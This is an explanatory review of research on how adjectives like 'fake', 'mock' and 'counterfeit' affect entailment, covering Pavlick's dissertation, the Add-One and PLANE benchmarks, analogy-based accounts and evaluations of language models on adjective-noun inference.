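Deleting the same adjective could give opposite results. Workers told that a man "took part in a mock debate" agreed that he took part in a debate, but when told that a prisoner had been subjected to a "mock execution", they rejected the inference that he had been subjected to an execution. Pavlick and Callison-Burch explain this by the properties that matter in each sentence. People at a mock debate do exchange arguments, whereas a mock execution lacks the most important property of an execution, the prisoner's death. Dropping "mock" therefore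 leaves a nearly correct picture of the debate but a badly misleading one of the execution.

Some examples are poor tests. In "this past season", the word "past" is not privative. In the conference paper, deleting "counterfeit" from "counterfeit medicine" produces a contradiction, but the dissertation places the phrase in the asymmetric group, where deletion gives entailment. The classification may have changed because the paper used the majority answer and the dissertation used the average rating. The sentence is a poor choice in any case, because it is about pharmacists who *denied* selling counterfeit medicine. "Denied" can reverse an entailment just as "no" does, so the answers are weak evidence about whether counterfeit medicine is medicine.

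### Is a fake gun a gun?

The traditional classes concern sets of things, so these results do not refute them. Pavlick and Callison-Burch asked whether a statement about a fake gun would also be true of a gun, and acknowledged that this is different from asking whether a fake gun is a gun. But the results count against programs that used the classes to decide which sentences follow from which. Pavlick concluded that such programs gain little from separating the classes. That seems fair for "alleged" in news text, but a program that deleted every "mock" and "fake" would make some serious mistakes.

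Later researchers did ask about set membership. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024) describes ratings for 798 phrases, each in a question of the form "Is a fake watch still a watch?" The phrases combine 102 nouns with six adjectives usually classed as privative and six usually classed as subsective.

People never judged a counterfeit dollar bill to be a dollar bill, but they typically judged a fake watch to be a watch. They did not judge a homemade cat to be a cat, although homemade things normally do belong to the category the noun names. The answer could also depend on context. A fake crowd of paid actors may count as a crowd, while painted dummies on a film set are less likely to. Short descriptions written to favour one answer moved people's ratings in the intended direction. These results are stronger evidence against a fixed class of privative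 adjectives than anything in the 2016 studies, because they concern category membership directly.

Linguists had already proposed ways to do without a separate class of privative adjectives. Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, explains why listeners stretch "gun" to include fake guns. Adjectives carry presuppositions about the nouns they modify, and "fake gun" would apply to nothing if "gun" covered only real ones. Linguists call this forced adjustment *coercion*. The broader meaning of "gun" also explains why "real gun" isn't redundant. Part of Partee's evidence comes from Polish, where speakers can separate some adjectives from their nouns in a sentence. She finds that the pattern of which adjectives allow this is much more orderly if privative adjectives count as subsective.

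Del Pinal (2015), in *Dual Content Semantics, privative adjectives, and dynamic compositionality*, relies instead on the parts of a noun's meaning that do not determine what it applies to. He argues that these parts belong to the word itself, and are not just general knowledge, because people need them to interpret phrases like "fake gun" and "counterfeit document". On his account, a fake gun can share much of what people associate with guns without being one.

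Pavlick suggests that a listener who hears only "ID" can assume it is genuine, because a cooperative speaker should say so if it is fake. This is an *implicature*, a conclusion drawn from what someone chose to say or leave out. It would explain why inserting "fake" gives a contradiction even if the meaning of "ID" does not exclude fakes.

She and Callison-Burch did not test this idea, and their data cannot distinguish it from a simpler explanation, that most IDs are genuine and readers assume the likely case. Speakers can cancel an implicature, which suggests one possible test. "He showed an ID, but it was a fake one" sounds normal, while "he showed a cat, but it was a dog" does not. This contrast fits her suggestion, but it fits Partee's idea of stretched nouns equally well.

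The accounts by Partee and Pavlick are compatible, and together they account for the asymmetry. "ID" on its own suggests a genuine one, and "fake ID" makes the listener stretch the word. But a listener could stretch "execution" as easily as "debate", so something else must explain why only one of them survived the deletion of "mock". Del Pinal's richer noun meanings help more here, since a mock debate and a mock execution keep different parts of what their nouns convey. His theory would still need a way to determine which parts matter in a given sentence, which was the point Pavlick and Callison-Burch had emphasised.

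All three accounts assume that people build the meaning of a phrase from its parts. People might instead reason by analogy, and conclude that a counterfeit scarf is a scarf because a counterfeit watch is a watch. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* reports two tests of whether analogy is enough. In one, a computer model predicted the ratings of a phrase from those of similar, more common phrases. It did well on many phrases but had trouble with unusual cases such as "homemade money", since "homemade" rarely changes what something is. In the other, people told to answer by analogy rated several phrases significantly differently from people who weren't told to. Analogy would account for much of the data, but probably not all.

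### Modifiers as lists of properties

If these inferences depend on properties, a program has to identify which properties a modifier implies. Pavlick and Marius Pasca made a first attempt at this with labels such as "1950s American jazz composers", considering only subsective modifiers. Their method had four steps.

1. The program searched about 30 million simple facts, extracted from roughly a billion web documents, for ways in which the noun or its known members relate to the modifier. An American company turned out to be "based in America", an American composer "born in America" and an American novel "written in America".
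2. Each property p received a weight w(p), based on how often it appeared in the facts.
3. For each candidate e, such as Charles Mingus, the program added up the properties that the facts confirmed, where n(e, p) is the number of times they attribute p to e:

score(e) = Σ_p w(p) · n(e, p)

4. For a label with several modifiers, a candidate needed some support for every one of them, and the program averaged the scores.

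This formula ranked famous people too high because the web contains so many facts about them. Its top "Russian art critics" were Jon Stewart and Ronald Reagan. Pavlick trained a classifier to correct for this, and its top results were Edmund Wilson and Denis Diderot, who were critics but not Russian.

She tested the program on 100 class names drawn at random from Wikipedia's category pages. It found at least one correct member for 36 per cent of them, compared with 12 per cent for the best pattern-based baseline, which looked for phrases like "jazz composers such as Mingus" and could combine the results for separate modifiers.

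That measure does not penalise wrong answers. A method that ignored the modifiers and returned every composer for "American composers" found a correct member for 70 per cent of the names, but its mean average precision was 0.01. The property model had a mean average precision of 0.24 and the pattern-based baseline 0.62, counting only the classes for which each method returned something.

Pavlick argued that the pattern-based baseline did better only because it attempted just the easy classes, and that the property model did about as well on those. Her own manual check makes this doubtful. For 25 class names that the baseline could handle, 42 per cent of the property model's top ten answers were correct, against 78 per cent of the baseline's. The baseline may have had an advantage in this check too, since in her examples it returned only one or two names per class.

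Some failures came from assuming that the most frequently mentioned relation defines the phrase. Web pages often mention that actors have children, so the program interpreted "child actor" as an actor who has a child. Pavlick proposed looking instead for properties that separate child actors from other actors. She also suggested extending the method to phrases like "former senator", where it would have to find what distinguishes former senators from senators.

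## What trained systems learned, and the later questions of the Brown lab

Pavlick and Callison-Burch also used their judgements about inserted adjectives to test computer programs. In their Add-One task, the hypothesis repeats the premise with one adjective added. The program should answer "yes" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, and "no" if it contradicts the premise or if the relation is unknown.

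### The Add-One task

The task has 4,481 pairs for training, 510 for development (adjusting a system before the final test) and 387 for testing. No adjective-noun combination in the test appears in the training data, though each word may appear there in other combinations. The researchers dropped pairs with an average rating between 3 and 4 on the five-point scale, so the test contains only fairly clear cases.

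They trained several kinds of system. Some compared the two sentences by features such as shared words. One, called BIUTEE, searched for the series of edits from premise to hypothesis with the lowest total penalty, much as MacCartney's method does. Others were neural networks that Samuel Bowman and colleagues had built for SNLI, a set of more than 500,000 sentence pairs based on image captions. The best performer was a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a list of numbers after each one.

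| Strategy | Correct (%) | Approximate number out of 387 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 85 | 330 |
| Recurrent network | 87 | 337 |
| Each adjective's most common training label | 92 | 357 |
| Human agreement | 93 | 360 |

The network got about seven more of the 387 pairs right than always answering "no" would have. With that many pairs, a score of 87 per cent has a margin of error of more than three points in either direction, so this lead is weak evidence that the network had learned anything about adjectives.

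Looking up each adjective's usual label gave about twenty more correct answers than the network did. Pavlick and Callison-Burch concluded that the systems had failed to learn even the most likely effect of each adjective, such as that adding "possible" usually preserves the truth of a sentence and adding "brown" usually doesn't. The scores support this, but the small training set may explain much of the failure. When the researchers trained the same kind of recurrent network on only 5,000 SNLI pairs, it scored 67.0 per cent on SNLI, barely above the 65.7 per cent for always giving the most common answer. With the full training set, it scored 82.1 per cent.

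They also trained one network on all of SNLI before training it on Add-One, and it did no better than the recurrent network. SNLI may have been poor preparation because an adjective added to a caption nearly always brings new information, so captions give a network few examples of redundant adjectives to learn from.

The 92 per cent score is a problem for the test as well as for the systems. The lookup ignores both the noun and the rest of the sentence, so a program can do nearly as well as people without using composition or context, or representing why a derisive laugh is probably bitter. The human judgements had shown that both composition and context matter, but the test obscures this because the researchers filtered out many pairs on which people disagreed, and the yes/no format hides any change between "unknown" and "contradiction".

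Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, looked for another shortcut. They trained a network on the hypotheses of ten entailment datasets without showing it the premises. If such a network beats the most common answer, the hypotheses must contain clues to the label. On SNLI it scored 69 per cent, about twice the 34 per cent for the most common answer. On Add-One it answered "no" every time, which gave 85.27 per cent on the test set and 75.10 per cent on the development set. (The development set probably has more "yes" labels because it kept the borderline pairs and counted averages of 3.5 or more as entailment.)

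This does not show that Add-One is free of shortcuts. An Add-One hypothesis contains every word of the premise plus the new adjective, so a network that sees only the hypothesis could in principle have learned the adjective lookup, but it did not. The best Add-One result that Poliak and colleagues listed was 92.2 per cent, which matches the lookup's score.

### Later models and adjective-noun phrases

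In *Testing Large Language Models on Compositionality and Inference with Phrase-Level Adjective-Noun Entailment*, Bertolini, Weeds and Weir (2022) tested phrases without the surrounding sentences. Their benchmark, PLANE, has about 1.9 million items built from 312 adjectives and some 7,800 nouns. Each item tests whether an adjective-noun phrase entails its noun, a broader noun, or the broader noun with the same adjective.

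| Does the phrase entail... | red car | small elephant | fake gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| the noun? | car: yes | elephant: yes | gun: no |
| a broader noun? | vehicle: yes | animal: yes | weapon: no |
| the adjective with the broader noun? | red vehicle: yes | small animal: no | fake weapon: yes |

They tested BERT and RoBERTa, widely used language models of the late 2010s, along with smaller versions of both. With two solved examples in the prompt, the models averaged 53 to 62 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. A RoBERTa model trained on Add-One scored only 31, mostly because it kept predicting a neutral label.

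BERT did much better after training on PLANE itself, with 85 per cent accuracy on items whose adjectives and nouns were all new to it. But BERT splits rarer words into fragments, and some fragments are more common in one class of adjective than in another. Bertolini and colleagues found signs that BERT used the fragments as clues to the answer, so its accuracy may partly reflect those clues rather than composition.

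A more basic difficulty is that PLANE takes its labels from the traditional adjective classes. In PLANE, an alleged thief is never a thief and a fake gun is never a gun. People's judgements had called these assumptions into question, so a model that answered as people do would lose points. Bertolini and colleagues accept that some "false" items, such as the inference from "former president" to "politician", might seem true to people.

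Ross and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing large language models with people's ratings. When a short context settled the answer, the largest models they tested drew human-like inferences. Without context, people's answers vary, and a good model should reproduce that spread. The models did so for at most 75 per cent of the dataset.

Language models, like people, might reach such answers by analogy instead of composition. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* therefore also compares its analogy program with the best of these models, Llama 3 70B Instruct. The program stored people's ratings for 279 common phrases and based each prediction on up to five of them.

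The measure of success was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predicted and human ratings, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Repeated samples from the same human ratings differ by about 0.05. Llama scored 0.17, both on the whole dataset and on the 180 phrases that never occur in C4, a large collection of web text. The analogy program also scored 0.17 on the whole dataset, but only when it could return the ratings of phrases it had memorised. Its best score on those 180 phrases was 0.25.

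Llama and the analogy program also tended to make errors on different phrases. The program's errors accounted for only 12 per cent of the variation in Llama's, so Llama was probably not using the same kind of analogy. However, the program had only 279 phrases to draw on, while Llama was trained on an enormous amount of text that offered far better comparisons. The researchers admit that they cannot fully separate the limits of analogy from the program's shortage of examples. They also used C4 as a stand-in for Llama's undisclosed training text, so some of the "new" phrases may have appeared in Llama's training.

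The experiment with people has a similar weakness. Participants came up with an analogy in 56 per cent of cases, and for "homemade money" the analogy led them to a very different answer from the one people normally give. The introduction to *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* calls several such differences significant, but none of the phrases, which had at most twelve ratings each, showed a significant difference in the tests. The paper claims only that Llama *might* be composing meanings, which seems about right.

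Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested twelve open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on Add-One and PLANE. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions often did worse on Add-One. But a simple classifier trained on the models' internal states could recover the correct labels at better than chance. They concluded that the models encode compositional knowledge but fail to use it consistently.

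The scores suggest a duller explanation. The top Add-One score was 78.49, which three of the models share. The measure here is weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and weights the labels by how common they are. A program that always answers "no" has a precision of 0.853 and a recall of 1 on the "no" label, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.853 / (0.853 + 1) ≈ 0.920

Always answering "no" gives a weighted score of 0.920 × 0.853 ≈ 0.785, because "no" makes up 0.853 of the test and the "yes" label contributes nothing. The three best models scored exactly the same. On PLANE, five models scored 33.33, which is the score for always giving the same answer when half the labels are "yes".

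A drop from 78 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model lost ability. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 fell from 78 to 18 after instruction training, which could mean that it went from nearly always answering "no" to mostly answering "yes". The evidence from internal states may also have a simpler explanation. The adjective alone predicts 92 per cent of the Add-One labels, so a classifier that merely detects which adjective is present would beat chance. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that the models use the information the classifier found. All twelve models date from 2023 and 2024 and were small even then, so these results don't show what the leading systems of late 2026 can do.

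### The dissertation's closing questions

Pavlick ended her dissertation by asking how much of a word's meaning a program can work out in advance and store, and how much it must infer each time from context. In her own work, the PPDB labels stored everything, the adjective studies suggested that very little could be stored, and the property model stored what each modifier implies.

She also asked how to get neural networks to represent things separately from their properties. She argued that people seem to use representations that are flexible but still distinct enough to combine like symbols, and wrote that the networks in the Add-One experiment had not learned to represent nouns and their modifiers in this way. That may well be true, but the experiment could not show it, because a program can pass the test without such representations, and one trained on so few examples can fail for other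 reasons.

To handle context, Pavlick suggested treating interpretation as probabilistic reasoning about what a speaker means. Such methods still work on symbols, so she wanted to "coach" networks towards representations the methods could use.

### What the lab studies

Pavlick, who is also a research scientist at Google DeepMind, says the LUNAR Lab aims to understand how language "works" and to build models that understand it "the way that humans do". The lab also studies concepts, reasoning and learning in general, comparing how people and models achieve them. Several of its papers address questions that her dissertation left open.

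*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), by Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski, is about cases where people draw different conclusions from the same text. In Add-One, such cases were noise to be removed. Bertolini and colleagues cite the paper alongside the 2016 adjective study as an argument for treating entailment as probabilistic.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), Tom McCoy, Pavlick and Tal Linzen examined shortcuts in entailment models, including a tendency to answer "yes" when the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. That shortcut would not work on Add-One, because its two sentences always share nearly all their words. But both the paper and the adjective lookup raise the concern that a high score may come from something much simpler than understanding.

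Nam Do and Pavlick's *Are Rotten Apples Edible?* (2021) is probably closest in subject to the adjective studies. A model may associate apples with eating, but "rotten" should change its conclusion. According to Bertolini and colleagues' summary of the results, the task was hard for models once they could no longer rely on learned associations, even after further training. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* extends the question about things and properties to images, examining whether CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, keeps track of which property belongs to which object.

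*Break It Down* (2023), by Michael Lepori, Thomas Serre and Pavlick, looks for composition inside neural networks. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) describes the earlier paper's finding as evidence that networks can learn compositional structure in their weights without special symbolic machinery. This differs from the dissertation's view that networks would need guidance.

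Khandelwal and Pavlick studied questions that take two steps, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. In their notation, f maps the book x to its author and g maps the author to a birth year, so the answer is g(f(x)). They used 18 tasks of this form, including arithmetic and translation, and gave the model ten solved examples before each question.

Models often answered two steps correctly when asked separately but got the combined question wrong. Among questions where the model could answer both steps, the Llama 3 failure rate fell from 72 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 39 per cent at 405 billion. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, failed on 18 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are probably out of date.

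To see how a model reached its answer, Khandelwal and Pavlick used a technique called the logit lens, which translates the numbers in a model's middle layers into the words they best match. When a small Llama 3 model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus", "authentic" tended to appear in the middle layers before "auténtico" did. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they detected no trace of the director, and the model seemed to go straight from film to year. About 82 per cent of the examples fell clearly into one pattern or the other.

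Which pattern appeared depended on how the model represented the task. For some tasks, adding the same list of numbers to each input's embedding brings it close to the answer. The intermediate step was fainter in tasks where this shortcut worked better, and how well the shortcut worked accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation between tasks (r² = 0.65). Accuracy was only weakly related to the pattern (r² = 0.22), so working through the intermediate step was not clearly the better strategy.

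Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model treats whatever it has learned to represent well as a basic unit, and composes the rest. This resembles the dissertation's question about what to store and what to infer, except that training now determines the answer and the researcher has to discover it. The comparison is limited because a director's birth year is a fact about the world, and retrieving it is quite unlike working out how "mock" changes the meaning of "debate". The lens can also miss an intermediate step that the model represents in some other form.

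The resemblance also does not prove influence. The paper cites several of Pavlick's earlier works, but none from before 2019, and Pavlick does not mention her doctoral research when she describes the lab's aims. As a doctoral student she built resources that gave programs information about how meanings are related, but her lab now studies what networks have learned about such relations without being given that information.

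The best-documented use of the doctoral work is outside the lab. Poliak and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, Bertolini and colleagues at Sussex, and Dhar and colleagues in Copenhagen all ran experiments with Add-One.
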